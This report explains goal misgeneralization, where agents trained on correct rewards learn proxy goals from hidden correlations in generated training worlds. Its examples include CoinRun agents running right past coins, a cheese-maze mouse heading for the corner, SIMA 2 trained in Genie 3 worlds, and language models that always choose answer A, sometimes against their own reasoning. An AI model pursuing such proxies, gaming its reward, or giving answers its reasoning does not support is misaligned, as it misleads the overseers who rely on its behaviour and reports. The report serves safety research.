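# Hidden Spurious Correlations in Generated Training Worlds and Goal Misgeneralization

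## How a training world can teach an agent the wrong goal

Goal misgeneralization occurs when an AI agent stays competent in new surroundings but acts as if it were pursuing a goal its designers did not intend. One common cause is a training world in which the intended goal nearly always appears together with something incidental, such as a colour or a landmark. The agent can then learn to pursue the incidental thing instead. Computer programs and generative models now make thousands of these training worlds, and often nobody checks them before training begins.

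Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error. The agent receives observations, such as a picture of a room or the text of a web page, and responds with actions. Its policy is the rule for choosing an action based on what it has observed so far. In current systems, the adjustable numbers of a neural network encode that rule. The world, or environment, is whatever the agent acts on. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) defines an environment by its possible states, the actions it allows, how each action changes the state, what the agent can observe, and the reward, a number returned after each action. During training, the agent acts repeatedly and its policy is adjusted to increase the total reward, with early rewards counting slightly more than late ones. Deployment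 is the period after training when people use the agent.

Designers who want a versatile agent train it in many worlds. In *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents*, Zhang, Kong and colleagues (2026) define the aim of such training as maximizing the agent's average reward across randomly drawn worlds. That average can be very high even when the policy is badly wrong in a few worlds.

### Incompetence and the wrong goal

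An agent can fail in a new situation by losing its ability to act competently or by competently pursuing the wrong goal. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that failed in both ways. The agent moved through a simulated landscape and earned reward for visiting coloured spheres in the right order, which changed from one run to the next. During training, a partner bot visited the spheres correctly, and the agent learned to follow it. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing sensible. In another test, they left the view alone and replaced the partner with an "anti-expert" that visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent skilfully followed it around the obstacles and was penalised repeatedly, even though it could observe the penalties.

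Getting stuck is a failure of capability, while following the anti-expert is goal misgeneralization. Following the anti-expert lowered the score more. The follower went well below zero, while an idle or random agent would usually have finished with a score of 0 or 1. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) explains why this holds in general. An agent that keeps its skills can use them to reach arbitrarily bad states, whereas one that has lost them mainly causes accidents.

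The reward in the sphere experiment was correct throughout, because the designers rewarded the agent only for the right order. This makes the case different from specification gaming, where designers write a reward that does not match what they want and the agent exploits the difference. Designers can try to fix specification gaming by writing a better reward, but the reward in this experiment had no error to fix.

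Shah and colleagues define an agent's goal by its behaviour. An agent has a goal in a given setting if it does the corresponding task well there, even if it has no desire or inner representation of that goal. The intended goal is the one the designers want the agent to have. A proxy goal is a different goal that calls for nearly the same behaviour in the training worlds.

### Where the worlds come from

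A world generator is anything that produces training worlds automatically. The oldest kind is procedural code, in which a programmer writes rules and the program feeds random numbers into them to produce a maze or a game level. Zhang and colleagues value this approach because its explicit rules let people rebuild exactly the same world later and write tests for it. Before training, a person sees the code and perhaps a handful of samples, but not the full output. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) gave their agents a new maze for every attempt, in what they call a toy setting. One stage of training ran for three million steps with at most 200 steps per attempt, so it used at least 15,000 mazes.

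A learned world model is a neural network trained on recorded experience or video to predict what happens after a given action. Because it can keep predicting, it can serve as a simulator. The SIMA Team (2025), in *SIMA 2*, trained an agent inside worlds generated by Google DeepMind's model Genie 3, and the company's Gemini model scored the agent's attempts. The researchers sorted the worlds into urban ones for training and natural ones for testing, so they knew roughly what each contained, but their account of the training doesn't mention anyone checking the worlds. It is not obvious what a person would check, since there are no written rules to read. The network also predicts each moment from the last, so much of a world does not exist until the agent walks into it.

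Language models can also write environments as code. In *Agent World Model*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) started with 100 scenario names and had a language model write 1,000 working environments in areas such as shopping, travel and finance, with "minimal human participation" beyond the names. Software ran the code and sent error messages back to the model to fix. In *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026), a large general-purpose model writes game levels as code, fitting them to the agent's current skill.

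Some systems are harder to classify. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) is a language model that acts as an environment instead of writing one, predicting in text how a phone, a browser or a desktop computer will respond. For this report's purposes, that makes it a learned world model, and its regularities are as hard to identify by inspection as those of a video model.

### The blue lamp

Suppose a generator makes 1,000 buildings in which an agent must find the exit. Reaching the exit earns a reward of 1, and anything else earns 0. In 995 of the buildings a blue lamp hangs over the exit, and in the other five it hangs somewhere else. Nobody planned this pattern; perhaps one routine places both objects from the same coordinates, or a neural network learned it from pictures in which exits tend to be lit.

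An agent that seeks the exit earns the full reward of 1 in all 1,000 buildings, while an agent that seeks the lamp and stops there earns it in 995 and gets nothing in the other five. The lamp-seeking agent therefore collects 99.5% of the available reward.

An agent that seeks the lamp loses only half of one per cent of the available score, and that loss is the only penalty training gives it for having the wrong goal. Ordinary mistakes can easily outweigh this penalty. An agent that seeks the exit but gets stuck in one building out of a hundred averages 0.99, so it scores worse in training than the agent that seeks the lamp. If each policy update draws on 64 buildings picked at random, about 73% of updates include no building where the lamp and exit are in different places, and those updates cannot favour the exit over the lamp.

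The five exceptional buildings are distinguishing worlds, meaning worlds in which pursuing the proxy goal loses reward under the intended goal. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, write α for their share of the training worlds; here α is 0.005. The reward the best possible policy would get in a world, minus the reward the agent gets there, is the agent's regret. In an ordinary world the lamp-seeker's regret is zero, because walking to the lamp is walking to the exit. In a distinguishing world it loses some amount, L on average. Over the whole set its average loss is therefore

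(1 − α) × 0 + α × L = α × L,

or in words, the share of distinguishing worlds times the loss in each. With α = 0.005 and L = 1 that gives 0.005 again. If rewards run from 0 to 1, then L cannot exceed 1 and the loss cannot exceed α, however foolish the proxy goal may be. Abdel Sadek and colleagues build a theorem on this: once α is no larger than the margin by which training may fall short of the optimum, a policy that pursues the proxy goal everywhere can pass as near-optimal.

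The proportion of distinguishing worlds changes in deployment, but the agent's policy stays the same. Abdel Sadek and colleagues write β for the proportion the agent meets in deployment. If the lamp hangs away from the exit in 90% of real buildings, the same agent loses 0.9 of the reward instead of 0.005, or 180 times as much.

When α is zero, even unlimited training on the same worlds provides no evidence against the proxy. This was the case in CoinRun, a video game in which Langosco and colleagues trained agents to fetch a coin that was always at the far right.

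### Why the correlation stays hidden

Each of the 995 ordinary buildings looks normal on its own. The agent can reach the exit, it receives the reward when it does, and over a door is a sensible place for a lamp. The five exceptions look normal too. The link between lamp and exit is a spurious correlation, meaning that the goal and an incidental feature are statistically linked in training but may not be elsewhere. Inspecting one building cannot reveal this correlation, just as one toss cannot show that a coin is biased, because it is a property of the whole set of 1,000 buildings.

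Most quality control works on one world at a time. Li and colleagues find well-established methods for checking that an environment runs, that its task has a solution and that its reward check is accurate, but they describe research on the properties of a whole collection as preliminary. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company automatically reviewed all its reinforcement-learning environments and had people rule on the flagged ones, but by spring 2026 it was producing environments faster than it could vet them. During a freeze of about a month, it flagged more than 10% of the environments in its production mix. The faults it names are exploitable rewards, broken tasks and misconfiguration, and a reviewer can in principle find each of these by studying the one environment that has it. A reviewer studying a single building with a blue lamp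 over the exit would find nothing to flag, because the correlation between lamps and exits is visible only across many buildings.

Training worlds can score well on measures of diversity and still contain a spurious correlation. Li and colleagues warn that agents may overfit to surface patterns when worlds are too much alike, and a common technique is to discard worlds that resemble one another too closely. But 1,000 buildings can differ in size, floor plan, furniture and wall colour while the lamp stays over the exit in nearly all of them. To break the correlation, the lamp and the exit have to vary independently. Zhang and colleagues recommend a more targeted method, varying one component of a world and holding the rest fixed, but the components they list are broad, such as the available actions or the feedback, so a designer would still have to identify the lamp as something to vary.

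A person might do better than these checks, up to a point. Someone who compares 20 of the buildings has a 90% chance of seeing no exceptions, and a lamp over the exit in all 20 is a striking pattern to anyone comparing lamps. A spreadsheet with a column for the lamp's position could also reveal it, but it is hard to know which features to record. The lamp is what this literature might call a nuisance variable, a feature that should not affect what the agent pursues, and a realistic world has a great many of those. Some, like a faint texture or a slightly brighter patch of floor, have no everyday name. If procedural code generates the world, a programmer may happen to find the line that ties the lamp to the door, but a neural network has no such line to find.

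### What has to happen before it does harm

A spurious correlation in the training worlds causes harm only if the agent comes to prefer the proxy goal to the intended goal and the two are no longer correlated in deployment.

Langosco and colleagues consider it a weak assumption that some proxy exists, because complex worlds contain many things that correlate with success. They also require the training worlds to be varied enough for the agent to acquire real skills, since an agent that has only memorised sequences of moves will act incompetently in a new world. Varying the floor plans therefore helps to make the lamp-seeker dangerous, because it gains skills that work on new floor plans. It would not have learned to seek the lamp if the lamp's position had also varied.

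It is much harder to predict whether the agent will learn the proxy. Shah and colleagues explain that two policies can perform equally well in training but behave differently afterwards, and that which one the agent learns depends on the biases of the network and the learning method, and on chance. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn a proxy when it is simpler to learn than the intended goal or provides more frequent feedback. An agent might well learn to seek a lamp visible from across the hall instead of a door around a corner. However, agents have not consistently favoured the same features in experiments. Brown and Young trained agents to fetch coloured shapes in mazes, tested them on 276 pairs of objects, and found that shape generally influenced the agents more than colour. Langosco and colleagues had earlier trained agents to reach a yellow line. When offered a yellow gem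 and a red line, those agents went for the gem 89% of the time, matching colour rather than shape.

Brown and Young also found that preferences from a first stage of training persisted through a second stage with a different target. Examining the current generator may therefore not reveal the cause of a preference, since an agent might favour blue lamps because of something it learned before it entered the current set of worlds. Brown and Young built a simple model that predicts preferences from an agent's training history with good accuracy, but only for a few colours and shapes in small mazes.

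A lamp-seeking agent would do well if deployed in a city whose building code required a blue lamp over every exit. The link between lamps and exits can break when people move the agent somewhere else, and links like this can also break when the agent's own success changes its surroundings. Shah and colleagues show the second case in a small grid world where apples give reward, monsters reduce it, and shields give none but destroy a monster on contact. They trained one agent on runs of 25 steps, during which monsters were almost always present and collecting shields was sensible. In runs of 200 steps, the agent often destroyed all the monsters, then kept collecting shields when it could have been collecting apples. An agent trained on runs of 100 steps, long enough to include stretches without monsters, behaved almost identically to one trained on 200.

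## CoinRun: agents trained to fetch a coin learn to run right

CoinRun is a simple video game that researchers at the AI company OpenAI built to test whether a trained agent can cope with levels it has never seen. At the time, most researchers trained and tested their agents on the same levels, so a high score could come from skill or from memory. Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, wrote a program that builds a new level from any random number. The player's character starts at the far left, and a single coin lies at the far right. The obstacles between them, some of which move, kill the character on contact. The agent is rewarded only for fetching the coin.

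The program varies the difficulty of a level, the number of sections, the length and height of each section, and the frequency of obstacles. Cobbe and colleagues trained agents on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels and tested them on new ones. With the stronger of two network designs, an agent trained on 100 levels completed 99% of those but only 67% of new ones. An agent trained on 16,000 levels completed 98% of new ones, as did an agent trained on an unlimited supply of levels, which played about two million different levels in training.

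This was good evidence that the agents had stopped memorising, but no evidence that they had learned to pursue the coin, because the same program made the test levels and put the coin at the far right in every one. An agent that ran right, dodged every obstacle and ignored the coin would have scored just as well. The share of distinguishing worlds, α, was zero in both training and testing. The agents could learn to jump and dodge anywhere from the varied platforms and obstacles, but nothing in that variety favoured the coin over the end of the level as a goal.

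Cobbe and colleagues state in one sentence that the coin lies at the end of the level, and anyone who looked at three levels would have noticed it. Recognising this as a problem was harder, since prizes in games of this kind usually do lie at the end. The same paper includes a sister game, CoinRun-Platforms, where several coins are scattered at random and running right is not enough. Cobbe and colleagues used it as a harder test of memorisation and did not use it to check what goal CoinRun agents were pursuing.

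Later that year, Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019), in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, made CoinRun the first of 16 generated games in a collection called Procgen. They wrote that to master any of the games, agents must learn a policy "robust across all axes of variation". But the coin's position was not one of those axes. Their list of what the generator controls in CoinRun covers platform sections, crates and obstacles. Their test of what score was trivially achievable hints at this missing variation. A policy trained with its view blanked out scored 5 out of a possible 10 in CoinRun, but 1 in the hard version of Jumper, another platform game, where the player has to search an open world for a carrot.

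### Moving the coin

Langosco and colleagues trained CoinRun agents for 200 million steps on 100,000 generated levels. The coin was worth 10 points and sat against a wall at the right-hand end. They then tested the agents on levels with the coin at a random spot within reach. The agents still cleared the obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level.

An agent that ignores coins will still touch some that lie in its path, so Langosco and colleagues measured how often an agent would touch a coin it could not see. Their agents touched visible coins more often than invisible ones. The coin therefore seems to have attracted them somewhat, though not enough to make them turn back for it.

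They also trained a series of agents with randomly placed coins in a growing share of levels, and counted how often each agent died or got stuck and how often it reached the end of a level without the coin. Randomly placing the coin in only 2% of training levels made agents much less likely to reach the end without it, and larger shares reduced this failure further.

A small α makes it possible for the agent to learn the proxy but does not guarantee it. With α at 0.02, an agent that always runs right loses at most 0.2 points out of 10 on average, which is a weak training signal. But training lasted 200 million steps, and each attempt could last at most 1,000. The agent therefore made at least 200,000 attempts, including at least about 4,000 in levels with a randomly placed coin.

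Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different learning algorithm and a network with memory, averaging their results over ten training runs. Agents trained with the coin always at the end scored nearly the same whether a coin placed elsewhere was visible or invisible, so the points they earned came from bumping into coins by accident. The researchers then trained agents on levels where the coin could appear anywhere in the rightmost 20%. These agents fetched coins from anywhere in a level, including the first 80%, where they had never seen one in training. Most coins in the rightmost 20% lie short of the end, so an agent that just runs to the end can miss them, and this was apparently enough to tie the reward to the coin itself.

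Both repairs are easy for a designer who already suspects that the coin's position is a problem, but a score of 98% on new levels gives no reason to suspect it. Researchers have since used Langosco and colleagues' games to test remedies that require less foresight. One is an agent called ACE, which its developers trained on CoinRun. Another is training on high-regret levels, which Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried on the cheese maze described below.

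### Right, the end, or the wall

Langosco and colleagues replaced the wall at the end of the CoinRun level with one that the character could walk through. The agent reached this wall 114 times, and every time it kept moving right and passed through it. This is cruder behavior than some accounts of the experiment suggest. CoinRun often appears in arguments about AI risk, and *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes the agent as having learned the goal "go to the end of the level".

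As is common in reinforcement learning, their agents had an actor, which chooses the moves, and a critic, which estimates how much reward is still to come. Training uses the critic's estimates to adjust the actor. The researchers compared these estimates for 950 images from different stages of a level, with and without a coin in view. The estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. In the levels with the permeable wall, the estimate peaked just before the character went through.

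So a single training run produced two proxies. The critic learned to assign high value to the wall, while the actor learned to move right. Someone who tried to discover the agent's goal by examining only its critic would have predicted that the agent would stop at the wall.

### Cheese, keys and colours

Langosco and colleagues found similar failures in other Procgen games they had modified. In one, a mouse looks for cheese in a randomly generated maze. The cheese was always in the upper right corner during training, and when the researchers moved it, the mouse went to the corner anyway. They then trained agents with the cheese placed anywhere in a region around the corner, and enlarged this region from one experiment to the next. The agents improved, but they kept using the corner as a guide until the region was quite large. A designer therefore cannot assume that the 2% and 20% figures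 from CoinRun apply to another game.

In the keys-and-chests game, the agent collects keys and uses each one to open a chest, but it earns a reward only for opening chests. The training mazes held twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth having, but the test mazes reversed that ratio. There, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, though half of them were useless. Sometimes it spent the rest of the attempt trying to reach the key icons in the corner of the screen, which showed the keys it was already carrying. The spurious correlation here is a ratio between two kinds of object rather than a landmark or a colour, so a reviewer would have to count both kinds to notice it.

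In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) found a complication in the yellow-line maze experiment, in which agents went for a yellow gem rather than a red line. Shrinking the picture to the 64 by 64 pixels that the agent receives made the lines vanish about half the time, but the gems only about a fifth of the time. They redrew the objects to remove this difference and made the mazes smaller, which cut the time for one training run from 40 hours on a graphics processor to 40 minutes. The first agent they trained still preferred the gem, and they went on to train more than 1,000 agents.

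When a green line replaced the red one, many agents chose the line over the yellow gem. This is because computers store each pixel's colour as three numbers, for red, green and blue, and yellow is red and green together. In training, an agent can find a yellow line equally well by looking for high red values or high green values. On a plain black background, 100 agents that differed only in the random numbers used in training split about evenly between a red line and a green one. An agent's choice between those two lines accounted for 56% of the variation in its choice between the yellow gem and the red line, so the colour channel explains a good part of the original result but not all.

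Few people would list the green color channel among a maze's features. Testing one agent also doesn't establish how other agents trained the same way will behave. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents to reach a white line, and exactly one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly skilled. A developer who retrains an agent on the same worlds may get one that learns a different proxy.

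### Why running right is easier to learn

An untrained agent moves mostly at random. When it reaches the coin, it has travelled right to get there, so the reward reinforces a long series of rightward moves. The coin can affect those moves only near the end, because the picture is centred on the character and shows only the nearby part of the level. A crude habit can get much of the reward, since the blindfolded Procgen policy got half of what was available without seeing anything. An agent will therefore probably learn to run right before it learns to recognise a coin. Once it completes nearly every level that way, learning about the coin would add almost nothing to its score.

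Size on the screen may also matter, since a tall wall takes up far more of a small picture than a coin does. Langosco and colleagues traced which pixels most affected the critic's estimate and found that the end wall counted at least as much as the coin. These explanations are plausible but untested, because neither Langosco and colleagues nor Shah and colleagues varied the size of the coin or the width of the view to see whether the agents' goal changed.

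Brown and Young's 2026 experiments offer better evidence on how one feature crowds out another. They used mazes of 8 by 8 squares, in which an agent earned 1 point for reaching an object and lost 0.1 for every other step. The object was black, red or blue, and was a cross, a diamond, a plus sign or a ring, giving 12 combinations. They trained one agent on each combination, then trained copies of these agents on a second object. They also trained agents that encountered a decoy during training, which brought the total to 298. To measure preferences, they put each agent in mazes with two objects, 100 times for every pair, and recorded which object it reached first. Some of the test objects had a colour or shape that no agent had been trained to seek.

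One agent learned to fetch a red diamond and then a red cross. Because seeking red already worked, the second stage strengthened its preference for red, and it came to value the cross shape much less than an agent trained only on the red cross did. Across the two-stage agents, when the two targets shared a feature, that feature gained value and the new one gained little. In CoinRun, moving right could correspond to red and the coin to the cross. The parallel is loose, since CoinRun agents go through a single stage of training, but it suggests why an agent might see thousands of coins without learning to seek them.

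The order of training mattered less than this might suggest. Brown and Young's model for predicting preferences had an average error of 0.151, compared with 0.368 for random guessing. Ignoring the order of the two stages raised the error only to 0.153, while using only the last stage raised it to 0.204.

Agents' preferences were strongest for crosses and weakest for black. The maze walls were also black, so the colour did little to distinguish an object. Brown and Young attribute the general advantage of shape over colour to their use of a convolutional network, a type that scans an image for local patterns and that earlier researchers had found to favour shape. They tested only one network design and trained each agent once. Given Ramanauskas and Şimşek's findings on retraining, the preferences of any single agent in the study deserve some caution, although averages over many agents should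 be steadier.

When two cues are equally easy to learn, chance probably matters most in determining which one an agent uses. For example, agents trained to find a yellow line could use its red or green channel, and some relied on red while others relied on green. Running right and finding a coin are not equally easy to learn, and Langosco and colleagues saw the same failure in every training run.

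### Goals or habits

One could argue that the original CoinRun agent had a habit of running right rather than a goal. It had no memory, picked each move from the current picture, and did not stop when it reached the end of the level. Most of its behavior can be described as "press right, and jump when something is in the way".

The usual reply is that Shah and colleagues define a goal only by behaviour, and learning that the agent runs past coins out of habit doesn't help someone who relies on it to fetch them. This is sound, but a purely behavioural definition needs some limit, because without one a falling stone would have the goal of reaching the ground.

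Langosco and colleagues tried to supply one. Their test takes a recorded path, τ, and compares two explanations of it. The first treats whatever produced the path as an agent pursuing some reward function R. The second treats it as a "device", d, which simply maps each observation to an action or to a set of odds over actions. Each explanation averages over many candidates, weighted by how plausible they were beforehand (η):

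p_agent(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) η(R), summed over reward functions

p_device(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) η(d), summed over devices

Goal misgeneralization occurs if the reward in the new setting is low and, on average, p_agent is greater than p_device. The researchers tested this criterion on a 20-by-20 grid. They estimated a probability of more than 99.9% that an agent produced the paths that led efficiently to the goal's old location, and about 7% for paths that wandered at random until they reached a memorised route.

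These paths illustrate what the test should show in each case, but a script produced them. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that the calculation soon becomes impractical in larger worlds, and for CoinRun they relied on watching the agent. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) adds that they formally define goal-directedness but not how low a "low" reward has to be.

The objection is weaker in the mazes, where reaching the corner takes a different sequence of moves each time. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) studies the internals of one of Langosco and colleagues' cheese-seeking agents, trained with the cheese somewhere in the top right 5 by 5 squares. Several parts of the network tracked the cheese's position, yet the agent often went to the corner instead, so it didn't fail simply because it couldn't detect the cheese. Brown and Young's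 agents also chose consistently. The researchers gave each object a single score based on three-quarters of an agent's choices, and these scores correctly predicted which object it would favour in about 90% of the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties. A network could choose this consistently without planning, by rating colours and shapes and heading for whatever rates highest. Whether that counts as a goal is partly a matter of taste, but the behaviour is regular enough to predict where the agent will go.

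### From a small game to language models

CoinRun shows that an agent can learn the wrong goal from a correct reward and a vast supply of varied levels, but it is poor evidence of how often this happens. Shah and colleagues point out that researchers deliberately built many of the known examples to show this failure. CoinRun is a partial exception, because its designers had put the coin at the far right for ordinary reasons, years before anyone moved it. But it is a game with only one object worth having, and its agents begin training with no knowledge of coins or anything else.

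Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026), in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, ran a close equivalent of CoinRun on pretrained language models. They turned school mathematics problems into multiple-choice questions and used reinforcement learning to train models on 1,266 of them, with the correct answer always in position A. Every reward was accurate. They then tested the models on 135 new questions with the answers shuffled. Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model from Alibaba, chose A 99% of the time and got 26% right, about the same as guessing. The same model got about 67% right when trained on shuffled answers.

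Larger Qwen2.5 models mostly kept solving the problems, perhaps because they could already earn nearly all the reward that way, so the shortcut added little. That cannot be the whole explanation, because Llama 3.1-8B scored 82% after training on shuffled answers but only 31% after training in which A was always correct, when it chose A 94% of the time. All these models are small by the standards of late 2026, and the results do not support a general rule that bigger models are safe.

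Some of the models that had learned to choose A worked out the correct number in their written reasoning and then picked A anyway. For Qwen2.5-3B, Mishra and colleagues found this in 19% of answers when they checked the final number in the reasoning, and in 66% when another language model judged whether the reasoning supported the right answer. These estimates differ widely, so the size of the effect is uncertain. But a reader can use the mismatch between reasoning and answer to spot the shortcut, which isn't possible with a CoinRun agent because it produces no written reasoning.

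The researchers trained the affected models for 200 more steps on shuffled answers. Some recovered, but others kept choosing A, especially on unfamiliar material. In two of the three training runs of Qwen2.5-1.5B, the model still picked A for about 84% of 50 general-knowledge questions. Langosco and colleagues had mixed randomly placed coins into training from the beginning. Adding worlds that separate the goal from the proxy may work less reliably after a model has already learned the proxy, and a good score on the original task is not enough to show that it has worked.

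## SIMA 2 in Genie 3: an agent trained in worlds that a model generates

CoinRun's levels came from hand-written code, whereas Genie 3, Google DeepMind's learned world model, generates a world from a text prompt. According to *Genie 3* (Parker-Holder and Fruchter, 2025), a person can walk around in this world, which runs at 24 frames per second and stays consistent for a few minutes.

The DeepMind researchers who trained SIMA 2 in Genie 3 worlds call the result preliminary, and they report no misgeneralized goal. In their experiment, neural networks did most of what hand-written code had done in CoinRun, including determining whether the agent had succeeded.

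### From a prompt to a trained agent

SIMA 2 is a version of Gemini Flash-Lite, one of Google's faster and less capable models, that plays video games. It receives recent video frames and a written instruction, and responds with key presses and mouse movements, sometimes adding its reasoning or a reply. *SIMA 2* describes training the agent first on recordings of people playing video games, then with reinforcement learning on game tasks whose success software could check. None of this training used Genie, yet the agent could walk to places of interest in Genie 3's photorealistic streets and landscapes when asked.

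The team then trained SIMA 2 in urban worlds generated by Genie 3 and tested it in natural ones. Genie 3 can start a world from a text description or an opening image. The training and test worlds each had their own tasks, mostly to find or reach something. One training task was to find a lollipop in a candy store, and one test task was to reach a red mushroom.

After the agent attempted a training task, a Gemini model watched the video and scored the attempt from 0 to 100, with 50 or more counting as a success. The score depended on whether the agent completed the task, and needless actions lowered the score. The team then trained the agent on the scored attempts, and this cycle can repeat with each improved agent. They don't specify whether the agent learned only from its best attempts or also from its poor ones.

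Scores rose on nearly all the urban tasks, often by 25 points or more. The improved agent also outscored the original on most of the natural tasks, although it had practised only in cities. Because the score combines whether the agent finds the lollipop with how direct its path is, a rise of 25 points can mean that a clear failure became a success, or that an agent which already found the lollipop now takes a straighter path to it.

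### Who wrote the tasks

The full self-improvement system includes another Gemini model, the task setter, which observes the world and generates instructions that the agent can probably carry out. The task setter can also receive the agent's scores and assign more practice in weak areas. The team used it in ASKA, a Viking survival game that SIMA 2 had not trained on. In a separate ASKA experiment, they used a fixed list of human-written tasks to measure improvement on the same tasks between rounds.

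The Genie 3 run looks more like the second experiment. The paper describes a set of training tasks and three steps (generating attempts, scoring them and training on them), and it mentions no task setter at that point. The team's November 2025 announcement, also titled *SIMA 2*, describes a cycle that begins when Gemini provides a task, and says the team also used self-improvement in Genie worlds. But the announcement describes the system in general, so its account may not apply to this run. The task list was probably fixed, but the published accounts don't establish whether people or Gemini wrote it.

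Whoever writes the tasks decides which objects become goals. A person looking at the opening view of a street will tend to pick something that stands out, and a model told to propose achievable tasks might do the same. If this happens often enough, "go to the most conspicuous thing" becomes a proxy goal that works in nearly every world.

### Where a correlation could enter

Suppose someone needs candy stores for the lollipop task. The obvious prompt describes a store containing a lollipop, and a careful writer might add that the lollipop is by the till, so that the agent has a fair chance of finding it. Thirty prompts like that would create a correlation between the goal and the till before Genie 3 generated any stores.

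TechRepublic's *Google's Genie 3 Simulates 3D Worlds for AI Training* quotes Google as saying that Genie 3 "is not aware of the agent's goal" and simulates the future from the agent's actions. This makes it less likely that Genie 3 will keep putting lollipops in the path of an agent whose task involves them. But the goal can still influence the world through the prompt, because a lollipop task needs a world that contains a lollipop.

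The world model can introduce correlations that are not in any prompt. For example, it might place the requested object near the middle of the first view, or in good light, because photographers and film crews do. Researchers have measured similar unrequested correlations in text-to-video models, but the SIMA team did not look for them in Genie 3.

The split between urban and natural worlds could have exposed some of these links. If an agent had learned to head for the till, that habit wouldn't help it in a forest, so its scores there should stay flat or fall. This makes the split a tougher test than new CoinRun levels, where the coin was always in the same place. The improved agent did not beat the original on every natural task. The exceptions would be the obvious tasks to check for a wrong goal, but the team doesn't analyse them.

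A single score would not be enough for that analysis, because an agent that gets lost among the trees and an agent that walks straight to a red flower both fail to reach the red mushroom. Someone would have to watch the videos to tell the two failures apart. Getting lost is a realistic explanation, since the team found that in video games agents tended to fail because they explored poorly, while people more often ran out of time.

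The split could not have exposed a spurious correlation that holds in both cities and forests. Genie 3 made the worlds and Gemini scored the attempts in both training and testing. If the requested object is usually the brightest thing in the opening view, an agent that learns to walk to the brightest thing will improve on both the training and test tasks. In the notation of the blue lamp example, α would be tiny in both sets of worlds. The gains on natural tasks are good evidence that the agent learned something general, but what it learned could be to walk to whatever stands out.

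### A judge with the same associations

The CoinRun program stores the coin's position and can detect when the character touches it. Genie 3 does not store a lollipop's position, so the team needed a judge that could work from video alone. The judge, like the agent, may associate the goal with the proxy.

In the earlier example of 1,000 buildings, a blue lamp hangs over the exit in all but five. A learned world model could generate such a set if most of the exits in its training data were lit. A reward model trained on similar images may treat a lamp at the end of a corridor as a sign of an exit. If the agent walks to a lamp in one of the five exceptions and stops, the video looks much like a success, and the reward model may score it as one.

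A small calculation shows how much this can change. Treat each score as a pass or a fail, and assume that the reward model judges the 995 ordinary buildings correctly. In the exceptional ones, let q be the chance that it passes an agent which has gone to the lamp, and r the chance that it fails an agent which has reached the exit. Then the average rewards are

lamp-seeker: (1 − α) + αq

exit-seeker: (1 − α) + α(1 − r)

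and the exit-seeker's advantage is α(1 − q − r). With a perfect judge, q and r are both zero and the advantage is α, or 0.005. With q at 0.6 and r at 0.2, it shrinks to 0.001. If q and r add up to more than 1, the advantage becomes negative and training favours the lamp. Adding more exceptional buildings, which is the obvious remedy when the judge is accurate, would then make matters worse, because a larger α multiplies the judge's error.

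An agent that learns to seek lamps from a reward like this is strictly a case of specification gaming, because goal misgeneralization requires a correct reward. The difference matters because more varied worlds can fix goal misgeneralization but may not fix specification gaming. When neural networks both generate the worlds and score the agent's attempts, investigators may have trouble telling which problem made an agent seek lamps.

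The SIMA team checked its judge against people by adjusting the written rubric until Gemini's scores agreed with human preferences between pairs of attempts in a small dataset. The human judgments the team describes collecting for this came from video games, so they are only indirect evidence about photorealistic Genie worlds. A small sample can also miss rare cases. If α were 0.005 and 100 attempts came from randomly chosen buildings, there would be a 61% chance that none took place in a building where the lamp and the exit were apart.

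In the game ASKA, the agent at first succeeded on fewer than a quarter of a fixed list of tasks. By the end, it scored above 50 on all of them, and its average score exceeded that of experienced human players. Gemini awarded those scores, so the agent may have become better than people at the tasks, or partly better at producing what Gemini scores highly. In a second ASKA experiment, the team instructed the self-improved agent through the game by hand, and it got much further than the original SIMA 2. It built a shelter within an hour, a result that didn't depend on Gemini's scoring because the game's rules determined whether the shelter existed.

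The Genie 3 run had no check like that. For some video-game tasks, the team had five people rate each recording, but they report no human ratings of the Genie attempts before and after training. Nothing in the results suggests that Gemini rewarded a proxy, but if it had, the error would have raised the scores in both training and the test.

Because the rubric rewards directness, it might also slightly favour agents that rely on proxies. An agent that walks around a red object to check that it is a mushroom takes more actions than one that goes straight to the nearest red patch. In worlds where red patches are nearly always mushrooms, the second agent would score higher.

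### Naming the goal in words

There is a good argument that SIMA 2 is much less exposed to this problem than a CoinRun agent, which had only the reward to learn its goal from. SIMA 2 receives its goal as a sentence, and because it began as a Gemini model, it could connect the words "red mushroom" with red mushrooms before it acted in any world. On this view, the goal is never ambiguous, and training only has to teach the agent how to reach it.

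The team's examples support the first half of this. When a user told SIMA 2 to go to the house coloured like a ripe tomato, it identified the red house in its written reasoning and went there. It also followed instructions in French, German and Mandarin, although all its gameplay instructions had been in English. In ASKA, SIMA 2 noticed a campfire in the distance, walked over and reported that it had found one. SIMA 1, which had learned language from scratch during gameplay training, struggled to find a campfire in ASKA even though it had met campfires in other games.

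Varied instructions may protect the agent even more than its vocabulary does. An agent that always walks to the till does well when the lollipop is there, but badly when the next instruction in the same shop is to go to the door. With enough different instructions in each world, the only proxies that still work are those that change with the instruction, such as "the nearest thing of about the right colour", rather than a fixed landmark.

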